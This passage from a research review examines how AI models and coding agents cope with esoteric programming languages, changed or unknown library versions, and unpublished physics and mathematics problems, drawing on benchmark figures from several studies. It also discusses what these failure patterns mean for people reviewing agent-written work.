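- up to five rounds of correction, in which the model saw the interpreter's results
- rounds of correction with comments from a second model call acting as a critic
- a plan in pseudocode, which the model then translated into the language and revised after criticism

The solved examples raised scores by 0.8 points on average, which could easily be chance. The interpreter's results helped more. With them, GPT-5.4 solved 5 problems instead of 2 in Brainfuck and 9 instead of 2 in Befunge-98. Comments from a critic added no measurable improvement.

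Some of these figures may be older results for GPT-5.2 that stayed in the paper under the newer model's name. The March 2026 version of the paper gives the same counts of 5 and 9 for GPT-5.2, and the project page *EsoLang-Bench*, also from March, has the same statistical result for the solved examples as the later version.

*In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* tested other rare languages, including Pyth, and put a model's own solutions into later prompts after people had checked them. This raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.67% to 30.82%. Sharma and Chopra take the failure of their examples as a sign that models can't learn an unfamiliar language from a prompt, but the Pyth result suggests that this is too broad. Their examples were very simple programs, such as one that prints "Hello World", while the other paper's examples solved problems similar to the new ones, so the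 choice of examples may matter as much as the language.

### Failures of syntax and failures of translation

In some languages the models could hardly write a valid program. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of GPT-5.4's attempts failed before they ran. The Whitespace prompt told models to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks, but they wrapped their answers in formatting marks or added a line of English. A single visible character was enough for the interpreter to reject the program. Sharma and Chopra checked that the models could produce the right characters by giving them a correct Whitespace program, which the models copied exactly.

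In Brainfuck, most attempts ran but gave the wrong answer. The model usually identified the right calculation but made a mistake translating it into code, such as moving one cell too far. One model's first attempt at addition summed the two character codes and printed the result without converting it back to a digit.

This division is clearest for Brainfuck and Whitespace. For Befunge-98, the paper describes mainly wrong answers, but on the March project page, 93.4% of the failures are programs that crashed or never finished. Sharma and Chopra also link syntax failures to the rarest languages, but by their count Whitespace is more common than Befunge-98.

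For someone checking the work, a failure of translation is more dangerous than invalid code. An interpreter rejects invalid code at once, but a mistranslated program can run, print a plausible number and pass unless somebody tests it with the right input.

### Agents that can run their code

The models in the experiment above did not control the interpreter themselves. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) gave the same problems to six agents that could edit files, use a command line and run programs any number of times. It left out Unlambda because the language's interpreter was too slow.

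Each agent worked through the 80 problems for a language in one session and could reuse what it had written for earlier ones. It could submit up to three solutions to each problem, and a solution counted only if it passed all six hidden tests. The agent learned whether a submission had passed but never saw the tests' inputs or expected outputs.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
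|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80% | 80% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5% | 5% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5% | 11.3% |

Sharma and colleagues ran every session three times, and no agent's count for a language varied by more than two problems. The two strongest agents solved only one or two fewer problems out of 80 in a different harness. The last row is less certain, because the appendix lists that row's model as `kimi-k2-thinking`, which appears to be an earlier Kimi model.

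Scores on familiar code poorly predicted these differences. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are about 6 points apart on SWE-bench Verified (79.6% and 73.3%), but 62 points apart here. A reviewer who knew only the public scores might expect the two agents to perform about equally well in an unfamiliar language.

The change from the earlier experiment is most striking in Whitespace, where every model had scored zero and three of the agents now solved every problem. A model that can't reliably print invisible characters can still write a Python script that prints them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an 84-line script to do this before it attempted the first problem.

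### Writing a program that writes the program

In both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents wrote Python programs that generated the code they needed, instead of writing the unfamiliar language directly. They did this without any suggestion in their instructions, and Sharma and colleagues call it metaprogramming.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. For the fourth problem, adding two integers, it submitted 1,884 characters of handwritten code, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed all six tests. It reused the generator's functions for later problems.

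The generator helps because Brainfuck doesn't let programmers name memory cells. A programmer working by hand has to remember which cell holds the sign, which holds the carried digit and where the pointer is, and one extra arrow makes everything after it act on the wrong cells. In Python, the agent can name each cell and have a function work out how many arrows are needed to reach it. If a test fails, the agent corrects the function and generates the whole program again. Most of the work is then in Python, which is familiar, and the agent has to get only a few short Brainfuck patterns right.

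Sharma and colleagues tested how much this mattered by barring the two strongest agents from generating code. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 problems to 29, a drop of 62.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27. Both also solved far fewer problems in Befunge-98. The choice of Python wasn't important. The two agents solved 77 and 63 Brainfuck problems with JavaScript generators, and 79 and 55 with Rust.

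Part of the 62.5-point drop may come from the loss of some testing rather than the loss of generators. In the paper's main text, the ban is presented as the only change, but according to the appendix, the researchers enforced it by removing the command line, which an agent could also use to test many inputs at once or compare results.

The effect in Whitespace is also unclear. On their project page, Sharma and colleagues write that the ban barely affected Whitespace and Shakespeare, because the agents solved problems in those languages without generators. That doesn't fit with the 84-line generator in their appendix, or with their remark there that Whitespace programs have to be written by a script because ordinary text editors tend to corrupt them.

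### How much testing helped

Putting the two studies together gives a rough picture of what each freedom was worth in Brainfuck.

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Problems solved, of 80 |
|---|---|
| Give one answer | 2 |
| Correct it up to five times, using the interpreter's results | 5 |
| Work as an agent, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Work as an agent, generating Brainfuck from another language | 79 |

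The first two rows may show results from GPT-5.2, so a better model could explain part of the rise between the second row and the third. The agent also had unlimited test runs and could keep notes from one problem to the next. But the problems and the language were the same throughout, and the failure rate fell from 98% to 1%. Unfamiliarity did the most harm when the model could neither test its work properly nor restate the problem in terms it knew.

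Access to an interpreter was not enough for some models. In the March study, GPT-5.2 had one as part of OpenAI's Codex agent and solved 11 Brainfuck problems. In the later study, Sharma and colleagues varied how many times agents could run code on each problem, from 3 to unlimited. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more problems as the limit rose, but Claude Haiku 4.5 solved about 4 of the 80 problems at every limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved in Befunge-98 but not in Brainfuck.

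Telling weaker agents what the stronger ones had done also helped little. Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice to build a generator, store numbers digit by digit and test before submitting. With this advice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck problems, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8. They then added a small library of working Python functions for generating Brainfuck, without any solutions. Sonnet rose to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini to 53, while Haiku reached only 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini apparently could use a generator but couldn't build a reliable one.

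For Befunge-98, the only code in the library was a simulator for running programs. With the simulator, GPT-5.4 mini solved 64 problems, up from 11, although the model already had an interpreter. Sharma and colleagues don't explain why a second way to run programs helped so much. The simulator may have helped because an agent can call it from its own scripts and so test many cases quickly.

These results suggest that a reviewer should ask what the agent could check, as well as what it had seen in training. If the agent can run tests for a company's private scheduler, it may need only a few extra attempts to handle an unfamiliar rule. But if the code runs only on a production server that the agent can't reach, the agent is more like the models that had to answer without an interpreter.

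### Are these languages just harder?

The gap between 100% and 11.2% could reflect the awkwardness of esoteric languages as well as the shortage of training data. These languages are hard to write by design. Urban Müller created Brainfuck to see how small a compiler could be, and a person who had used it for years would still need much longer to sort a list in it than in Python.

Sharma and Chopra answer this objection in an appendix. They argue that difficulty alone doesn't reduce AI systems' scores to single digits, since these systems have solved olympiad problems and made new mathematical discoveries. They add that models remain accurate in Rust, which is less common than Python, and that on one symbolic task accuracy declined gradually as the problems got deeper.

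The mathematical examples don't really answer the objection that the notation itself may be hard to use, because they show only that models can solve hard problems in a notation they know. The comparison with Rust has a similar weakness, since Rust is both more common than Brainfuck and much easier to write. Sharma and Chopra also report no human results. The solutions one of them wrote show that the tasks are possible, but not how much longer a person needs to solve them in these languages than in Python.

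The agents' scores give the objection some support. In the public code that Sharma and colleagues searched, Brainfuck was about ten times as common as Befunge-98 or Whitespace and about a hundred times as common as Shakespeare. If scarcity were the main difficulty, agents should have done best in Brainfuck. Five of the six had their lowest or joint lowest score there, and all six had their highest or joint highest score in Whitespace. Among these four languages, how awkward a language is to write seems to matter more than how rare it is. All four are far rarer than Python, though, so scarcity could still explain much of the gap in scores between Python and these languages.

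Wu and colleagues' small rule changes avoid most of this problem, since counting from 1 is no harder than counting from 0. But the old rule competes with the new one, which doesn't happen when a model has no learned rule for the task. Sharma and Chopra accept that their evidence doesn't prove the cause, and they propose an experiment that would. Researchers would invent a small language whose syntax is as complex as that of a familiar one, then vary how much of it a model sees in training. The language would be equally awkward for every version of the model, so any difference between their scores would come from familiarity.

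## Unfamiliar libraries, new versions and specialist languages

Nearly all companies use software libraries, and libraries keep changing. A model's training data may not include a library, or may cover an older version of it well. The model may also have to write in a specialist language with little public code. All three are cases where the model lacks component familiarity, but they tend to lead to different mistakes.

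### Invented functions, outdated calls and borrowed habits

When a model doesn't know a library, it often invents a function with a plausible name. Suppose the private scheduler comes with a Python library called `nightjobs`, and an agent writes this without reading it:

```
import nightjobs
owner = nightjobs.get_owner(job_id)     # no such function
```

The real call might be `nightjobs.find(job_id).owner`. Python stops with an error when it reaches the second line, so anyone who runs the code will notice. Models also invent names in public libraries when the real name is rare. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a model writing a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The model identified the theorem about prime numbers that it needed, but called it `infinitelyManyPrimes_arithmeticSequence`. The library's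 name for it is `forall_exists_prime_gt_and_eq_mod`, which appears very few times in public Lean code.

With a well-known library that has changed, the typical mistake is an outdated call. GPT-4o mini wrote the first of these lines when a task asked for a plot in version 0.13.0 of the charting library seaborn:

```
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)          # older form
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw_adjust=1.5)   # version 0.13.0
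```

By that version, seaborn's developers had deprecated `bw`, meaning they planned to remove it. Deprecated arguments often keep working for a while with only a warning, so running the code may not prevent the mistake.

In a specialist language, a model may fall back on the habits of a commoner one. Triton is a language for programming graphics processors that looks like Python but reads memory differently. Gu and colleagues show the model Gemma 3 27B multiplying two lists of numbers in the ordinary Python way:

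```
accumulator += a[index] * b[index]                        # Python habit
accumulator += tl.load(a + index) * tl.load(b + index)    # Triton
```

OpenAI's o1 and o3 did not make this mistake.

### Updates released after the training cutoff

The most direct test of how models handle new library versions is *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It covers 270 changes made after December 2023 to eight popular Python libraries, including NumPy and SciPy. Of these changes, 45 dropped a function that had a recommended replacement, 128 modified a function, for example by renaming an argument, and 97 added a function. All 11 models tested had training data ending in 2023. Most were small open models, and the strongest was GPT-4o mini.

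Each model had to write a short example that used the updated function, and could not run any code. In the first condition, Ashik and colleagues gave the model only a description of the change, usually a sentence or two. In the second they added the function's full documentation, and in the third they also asked the model to reason step by step and check its code against the documentation before answering.

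A judge model classified each example by whether it adopted the change at least partly. Ashik and colleagues then ran the examples that did, using the exact version of the library. With only the description, 74.64% of examples adopted the change, and 42.55% of those ran. The paper's abstract reports the second figure as a share of all generated examples, which overstates the result. With full documentation, the two figures rose to 92.87% and 66.36%. Adding reasoning and self-checking raised the share that ran from about 66% to 74%, a relative gain of 11%.

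Multiplying out the counts gives the share of all attempts that both took up the change and ran:

| Kind of change | Description only | With documentation | With documentation and self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced function | 31% | 73% | 78% |
| Modified function | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| New function | 33% | 61% | 73% |
| All | 34% | 58% | 67% |

Once the models had documentation, they handled replaced functions easily, probably because 27 of the 45 cases involved functions that predated the training cutoff. They improved least on modified functions.

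These models are several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current agent fails. An example that runs may still misuse the function, and nearly half of the crashes that remained in the third condition were unrelated to the update. Many of these were syntax errors, which a current model would rarely make. The order of the rows is more interesting than the percentages, because it suggests that documentation helps less when a model has already memorized a version of the answer.

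### When memory contradicts the documentation

Researchers call this a conflict between memory and context. The model's weights favour one form of a call, and the prompt contains another. A simplified way to think about it uses the odds form of Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{new}\mid\text{doc})}{P(\text{old}\mid\text{doc})}=\frac{P(\text{new})}{P(\text{old})}\times\frac{P(\text{doc}\mid\text{new})}{P(\text{doc}\mid\text{old})}.$$

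If training has made the old form 50 times as likely as the new one, the documentation has to shift the odds by a factor of more than 50 before the model prefers the new form. A clear page about a renamed argument should do that easily. But a model may not give the page its full weight, especially if the page is long and the change small. A wholly new function has no old form to compete with, so the documentation only has to beat a scattering of guesses. (Models don't literally carry out this calculation.)

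The failures in the third condition fit this picture fairly well. Of the 195 examples that still didn't take up the change, 42.1% ignored the specification altogether and 16.4% used only the old function. With modified functions, the models' commonest failure was to call the right function and ignore the change to its arguments. NumPy 2.0 added a function called `unique_values`, and GPT-4o mini had its documentation in the prompt. It wrote this instead:

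```
unique_values = np.unique(array)
```

The model called the older `np.unique` and used the new function's name for a variable. The code runs and prints the right values, so it would pass a test of its output.

When a model failed to use a new function, it made up another one in 63% of cases, even though the prompt contained the real function's name.

Adding documentation sometimes reduced the number of working examples. CodeLlama-13B produced 44 working examples of modified functions from the description alone and 17 with documentation added. GPT-4o mini's count fell from 94 to 87. Ashik and colleagues don't explain this, but models may write more ambitious examples when the documentation shows them more options, and longer examples are more likely to crash.

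### Confusing versions that the model has seen

A model can also use the wrong version of a library even when it has seen the right one in training. For *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) wrote 328 Python problems about 26 libraries. Each problem specifies a library version released between 2014 and 2023. They chose versions that most of the models had probably trained on, so the difficulty was telling versions apart. The seaborn plot above is one of their problems.

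The best models of the time, including o1, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 48% to 51% of the problems with a single answer. Without a control set of problems about unchanged functions, we can't tell how many of the failures came from version confusion rather than ordinary difficulty.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tracks every public function of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy across 29 versions and separates functions that stayed the same from those that changed, appeared or disappeared. Models had to fill in a missing call in real code, name a function from its description, or recall its arguments for a given version. They had no tools or thinking time.

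Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on the functions that had changed. The gap was small for old library versions and grew with newer ones. Cipollone and colleagues report that closeness to the training cutoff doesn't explain this pattern. One possible explanation is that more public code uses the older forms. Functions that change may also be harder to use in the first place, which the comparison can't rule out.

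Stating the required version in the prompt made no measurable difference. Adding a description of the function, with its name removed, raised accuracy at filling in missing calls by 10 to 20 percentage points. Part of this gain must come from telling the model what the missing line was supposed to do, although Cipollone and colleagues present it as the benefit of documentation.

Most wrong answers named a real function from the same library, and models rarely made one up. A wrong but real function is harder to spot than an invented one because the code may run and do something slightly different from what was intended.

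### Imports and version numbers

Errors are common in code that uses libraries developers reorganise often. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, examined 100 files that Mistral and DeepSeek models had written with frameworks for building AI applications, such as LangChain. Of these files, 84 had at least one wrong, missing or unnecessary import. Of the 228 errors, 93 were wrong paths to real components, 79 were missing imports, 28 were imports the models had invented, 17 were deprecated imports and 11 were unused but harmless imports.

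The models usually identified the component they needed but not its current location. When Majdoub and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for a program that answers questions about a PDF, it also chose suitable LangChain components, but three of its import lines used locations that no longer worked. For example, it imported the PDF loader from `langchain.document_loaders` instead of the current location, `langchain_community.document_loaders`.

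These frameworks are an extreme case, and models are unlikely to have an 84% error rate with NumPy. A missing import also doesn't show that a library is unfamiliar, because a model can omit the import for a familiar library too.

Models also pick old versions when they choose for themselves. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to write a version number beside each imported library. The typical chosen version was 9 to 31 months older than the model's training cutoff, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4 the lag was about 16 months. Three quarters of all choices for `requests` were version 2.31.0, although the library has had more than 50 releases. About 11% of the version numbers did not exist.

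With these choices, between 19.70% and 63.20% of the programs, depending on the model, installed and passed an automatic check for mismatched calls. Between 36.70% and 55.70% of tasks included a library version with a known security flaw, and most of those flaws were public before the model's training cutoff.

The security figures need a baseline because Wang and colleagues filled in the latest release wherever a model gave no version, and the latest release can also have known vulnerabilities. When the models listed their libraries in a separate file, GPT-5.4 gave versions for only 6% of them, and 28.1% of its tasks included a vulnerable release. When it had to name versions, 46.2% of its tasks did. The 18-point difference is a better estimate of the harm caused by the model's own choice of versions.

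Asking the models to avoid vulnerable versions changed little, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's share of affected tasks rose by 4 percentage points. Giving them a list of suitable versions helped much more, cutting GPT-5.4's share of affected tasks from 46.2% to 10.9%. On a separate set of tasks with tests, the list raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate from 7% to 46%. GPT-5.4's pass rate stayed just under 50% with or without the list, so its remaining failures must have had other causes.

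Wang and colleagues make no claim about agents. Agents usually work on projects where someone has already chosen the libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined 26,760 code changes that agents had proposed to public projects. Only 1.3% added a new library, and in those cases the agents generally handled version numbers well. The risk therefore seems greatest when an agent starts a project from scratch.

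### What documentation and error messages repair

Misra and colleagues tried several kinds of help on their version problems. The table gives an example of each.

| Help | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error from one visible test | GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 63.4% |
| Documentation found by a search | GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% |
| A sandbox for running code, added to web search | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.7% | 55.3% |
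| A coding assistant with internet and command line | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 48.8% |

Error messages helped every model. They raised the score of GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest OpenAI model tested, from 33.8% to 67.7%, level with much larger models. But the fixes were partly superficial. Before seeing the error, GPT-4.1 scored almost the same on the visible test and the fuller hidden tests. Afterwards, it passed the visible test on 76.8% of problems and the hidden tests on only 63.4%. A reviewer who relies on the tests an agent used for its own repairs will overestimate how much of its code works.

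The documentation results probably understate what good documentation can do, because the search found only about half of the relevant pages. The sandbox usually helped, though Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with it in one of three search set-ups.

The last row of the table compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet answering once with the same model inside Claude Code. Claude Code could have looked up every function and run every line, but it solved no more problems than the model alone. Misra and colleagues don't report how often it tried to do either. These are 2025 systems, and current agents run their code much more readily, but an agent still has to open the documentation to benefit from it.

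Majdoub and colleagues separated the effects of documentation and checking. They built a system that finds the relevant documentation, writes the code, and then has the model compare the code with the documentation and revise it. On 300 tasks, the system reduced GPT-5's library errors from 168 to 104. They also tested DeepSeek-V3 with one part of the system removed at a time. DeepSeek-V3 made 196 errors on its own and 114 with the full system. Removing the documentation search raised the count from 114 to 177, while removing the compilation step raised it only to 132.

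That doesn't mean running code is less useful than reading about it, because the compilation step checked only the syntax and whether the required packages were installed. It never executed the program, so it could not have detected a call with an outdated argument. An agent that runs its code gets far more information, as the results in esoteric languages showed.

### Specialist languages and in-house code

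Models do worse in rare programming languages when they get one attempt. Gu and colleagues cite results in which Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B solved 83% of a set of short exercises in Python but 27% of the same set in D, a general-purpose language with few users. They also show o3-mini writing Lean 3 syntax when asked for Lean 4, although the two versions are incompatible. Their explanation is that most models were trained on much more Lean 3 code.

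COBOL is widely used but presumably rare in training data. Gu and colleagues cite an estimate of over 220 billion lines in use, much of it in banking, and banks don't publish their systems. The same may be true of the languages engineers use to design chips, since companies guard that code closely too. One-shot scores like those for D probably exaggerate the difficulty for an agent that has a working compiler, but not for one that can't access the bank's mainframe.

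Better evidence on in-house libraries comes from agents that could read and run the code. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had some agents write new libraries, which three weaker agents then used to solve 242 programming problems in four languages. Because the libraries were new, no model could have trained on them. For comparison, the same three agents also worked with an established public library and without a library.

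They passed between 84.1% and 86.6% of the tests in every condition, and 86.4% with no library. Using a library that nobody had seen before therefore barely reduced correctness.

The result is encouraging, but the agents were told to read the documentation, so it doesn't show whether they would have done so unprompted. Every problem could also be solved without a library, and agents often rewrote features the library already had, so a confusing library could make their code longer without causing a failure. On 11 of the 15 library-writing tasks, the agents reproduced the basic design of the established library, which made the new libraries less strange than they might have been. A company's old internal library, for example, may not follow any design a model would recognise.

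The length of the programs is more informative than the test results. Orlanski and colleagues found that libraries written by Claude Opus 5.5 scored slightly higher than established ones (48.9 against 46.6) on a measure that combines correctness with simplicity. Libraries by weaker designers did worse, and most of the excess code the researchers examined came from interfaces that were rigid or hard to use. In Haskell, a less common language, agent-written libraries scored lower than using no library in about 70% of cases. The quality of a library's design seems to have mattered more than whether the agents had seen the library before.

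*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) tests agents on 199 tasks that involve adding features to Scorch, a specialist framework that extends PyTorch to handle data that is mostly zeros. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 64.8% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 58.8%. These scores can't be attributed to unfamiliarity, because Scorch is public, its interface imitates PyTorch's, and the benchmark doesn't include a better-known framework for comparison. A pass also depends partly on tests that the agent wrote. The 31 tasks that both agents failed mostly required changes across the whole compiler, which suggests that difficulty was a large part of the problem.

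### Does error rise steadily with distance?

A slightly changed library may be more dangerous than a new one, because the agent is less likely to look anything up. If so, errors don't increase steadily from familiar libraries to changed ones to unknown ones, and reviewers can't rely on unfamiliarity alone to decide which tasks to check first.

Suppose that an agent's first draft is wrong in a share *w* of cases and that it finds and repairs a share *r* of those mistakes. The errors left for the reviewer are then

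$$w\,(1-r).$$

To illustrate with invented figures, an agent might get an unchanged library wrong 5% of the time and repair half of its mistakes, which leaves 2.5%. With a slightly changed library, it might be wrong 30% of the time and repair 40% of its mistakes, because the old calls often still run. That leaves 18%. With an unknown library, 80% of its first guesses might be wrong, but nearly all of them would crash or send the agent to the documentation. If it repairs 90% of them, 8% remain. In this example, first drafts get steadily worse as the library becomes less familiar, but the finished work has the most errors when the library has changed slightly.

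First drafts seem to get worse with distance from the training data, at least for stronger models. With only a description of the change, GPT-4o mini produced working examples for 73% of the modified functions and 35% of the new ones. Newly added features were also the hardest type of change in the problems by Misra and colleagues. The average across all 11 models tested by Ashik and colleagues shows no such difference, but the weaker models did badly on everything.

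Models given documentation can do as well on new functions as on modified ones, or better. With documentation, GPT-4o mini succeeded with 70% of new functions and 68% of modified ones, and the figures across all 11 models were 61% and 50%. The four DeepSeek-R1 models still did worse on new functions with documentation alone, but did better on them when they also checked their own code.

None of those models could decide whether to look something up, since the documentation was either in the prompt or absent. Cipollone and colleagues argue that the danger comes from this decision, but they tested models without tools, so they did not observe any agent failing to look something up.

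The best evidence from working agents concerns outdated instructions rather than outdated memory. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) gave four agents that could run commands either an old or a current version of a project's Skill, a file that tells agents how to do a particular kind of work there. With the current version, they took the required action an average of 23 percentage points more often. On 62 of the 80 tasks, every file and command named in the old version still existed, so following it would not have led to a missing file. The difference on those tasks was still 22 points. The agents apparently followed stale information without discovering from the project that it was stale.

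The comparison with Orlanski and colleagues' new libraries suggests that agents cope well with something wholly new when they have to read about it, but badly with something slightly out of date that seems to work. However, the two studies used different agents, tasks and measures.

There is also some evidence against the idea. Changes in what a function does, as opposed to its name or arguments, are the least likely to cause a crash, yet they were the easiest type in the problems by Misra and colleagues, with success rates of 55% to 65% on the first attempt. Error messages helped less with these changes than with new features, which would be expected if the mistakes produce fewer error messages, though there was also less room to improve. Such changes were the rarest type in the collection, so these rates are based on few problems.

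No published study seems to have tested this question directly. A good test would give agents the same tasks with three versions of one library: the original, a copy with a few altered functions, and a copy with every name changed. The agents would have accurate documentation for each version and a way to run code, and the researchers would record how often they consulted the documentation. The researchers would also need to vary whether the old calls crash or keep running, because a crash lets the agent notice the change and correct its code.

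## Problems with no published solution

An agent can usually read the documentation for a library released after its model's training cutoff, but it can't look up the answer to a problem with no published solution. In 2026 agents solved many such problems and did badly on others, whereas a simple link between novelty and failure would predict that they mostly fail. One possible reason is that some of these problems can be solved with a method the model already knows, just as long multiplication works on a new pair of numbers, while others need a method it hasn't seen. The model lacks task exposure in both cases, but it lacks method familiarity only in the second.

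### New cases of known calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one without AI in about a day or less. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that the old answer gave no clue to the new one.

One problem is to find the Page time of a certain black string in four dimensions. The Page time is a quantity from the theory of how black holes release information. A published paper treats a similar setup in five dimensions. The agent has to find or remember that paper, rewrite its equations for four dimensions, and solve them numerically, taking care at the end points, where the equations break down. One of the physicists who wrote the paper needed about a day to do this.

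Every agent could write and run code. Chandra and colleagues tested each one once with web access and once without.

| Agent's model | Solved with web access, of 50 | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

At first GPT-6 Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes, but when the physicists rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers agreed with the corrected versions. When an agent is this accurate, its disagreement with an expert is no longer good evidence that the agent is wrong. If experts erred on 6% of such problems and the agent on 2% (invented figures), the experts' errors would cause about three quarters of their disagreements.

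A single failure in 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%. Some contributors used AI tools to work out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked. They also had no matched set of published problems, on which the weaker agents might have done better. Astra scored 98%, so it could have done only slightly better on such a set.

The difference between the two columns is small. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from research papers, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. The problems were therefore new tasks that used familiar methods. Astra's result shows that an agent can be very reliable on tasks it hasn't seen before, but not how reliable the same agent would be with an unfamiliar method.

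### Mistakes copied from the nearest paper

Some of the other agents' mistakes came from following the published work that most resembled the problem. On the black-string problem, Gemini and GLM used the paper's five-dimensional formulas without adapting them to four dimensions. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a relevant paper instead of using the data specified in the prompt, but only when it had web access.

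Like outdated library calls, these mistakes are easy for a reviewer to miss because the formulas and data are real and come from a relevant paper. There were only a few such cases, but they fit the suggestion that a near match can be more dangerous than no match.

Astra's one failure with web access was of a different kind. The problem gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. The writer of such a problem can start from the equation, but the solver has to work backwards from the curve. The intended answer also depends on reading the prompt loosely. No agent solved the problem, and its difficulty and vagueness explain that at least as well as its novelty does.

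### A conjecture from 1931

The physicists knew the answers to their problems, but nobody knows the answers to open problems in mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested agents on 68 conjectures that were open as of August 2026. Bloom chose them for their interest and apparent difficulty from questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős asked or popularised. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra disproved one of the conjectures, which dates from 1931.

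The conjecture concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. For a set of *n* numbers with largest member *N*, Erdős conjectured that *N* can't be too small. There should be some constant *c* > 0, the same for all such sets, with

$$N \ge c \cdot 2^n.$$

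The powers of two give a ratio *N*/2<sup>*n*</sup> of exactly 0.5, and {3, 5, 6, 7} gives 7/16, or about 0.44. Mathematicians had brought the ratio down to about 0.22. They had also proved that it can't fall faster than a constant divided by √*n*, which left open whether it could approach zero. Astra proved that some sets have ratios as close to zero as one likes, so no constant *c* works.

The proof uses a sequence of ever larger square matrices of fractions whose determinants shrink towards zero. The matrices also have other properties that allow a set of the required kind to be constructed from each one. The proof does not show how large *n* must be to reach a particular ratio. Bloom later reinterpreted the proof in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

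It is less clear whether this counts as an unseen method. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a solution to an open problem often combines known techniques in a new way, and that experts need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. Nobody had published this argument, but the model's training data presumably included the techniques it combines.

Checking that the proof is correct is much easier than judging its novelty. The agent had to write the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A separate program, Comparator, then checked that the submission proved exactly the conjecture or its negation, that it assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and that every step passed Lean's kernel, the small core that verifies proofs. A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement expresses what Erdős meant, but can know the proof is valid without following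 it.

### Counting the failed attempts

Adamczewski and Bloom also report that, with one attempt per conjecture and a limit of $300, Astra settled 2 of the 68, and the four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, settled none. The disproof of the 1931 conjecture isn't one of the two, because it cost $405. After further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra had settled five conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It made another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures, and all 172 failed.

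Astra settled one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. Its overall success rate was about 7%, so six successes in six attempts would be extremely unlikely if every attempt had the same chance. No solution to any of the 68 was public, so task exposure can't explain why the agent always solved some and never solved others. The unsolved ones may be harder or further from known methods, but there is no good way to measure that distance before someone finds a proof.

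Most announcements of AI proofs don't include such figures. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao, "Successes are announced and failures are not." OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents "a selection of ten results" on problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. AI agents have also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. These proofs show what agents can do, but an error rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. Ten successes in 12 attempts would mean a failure rate of 17%, while ten in 1,200 would mean 99%.

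An agent can fail often without many of its errors reaching a reviewer. In the $300 runs, Astra's other 66 attempts ended without a verified proof, which wasted money but could not mislead anyone. The risk of misleading a reviewer is greater where no program can reject a bad answer.

Agents succeed more often when a problem is new but known to be solvable. In First Proof, mathematicians contribute problems they have solved in their own research but not published. In the second round, at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. A single agent would probably do worse.

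### Inventing a training method

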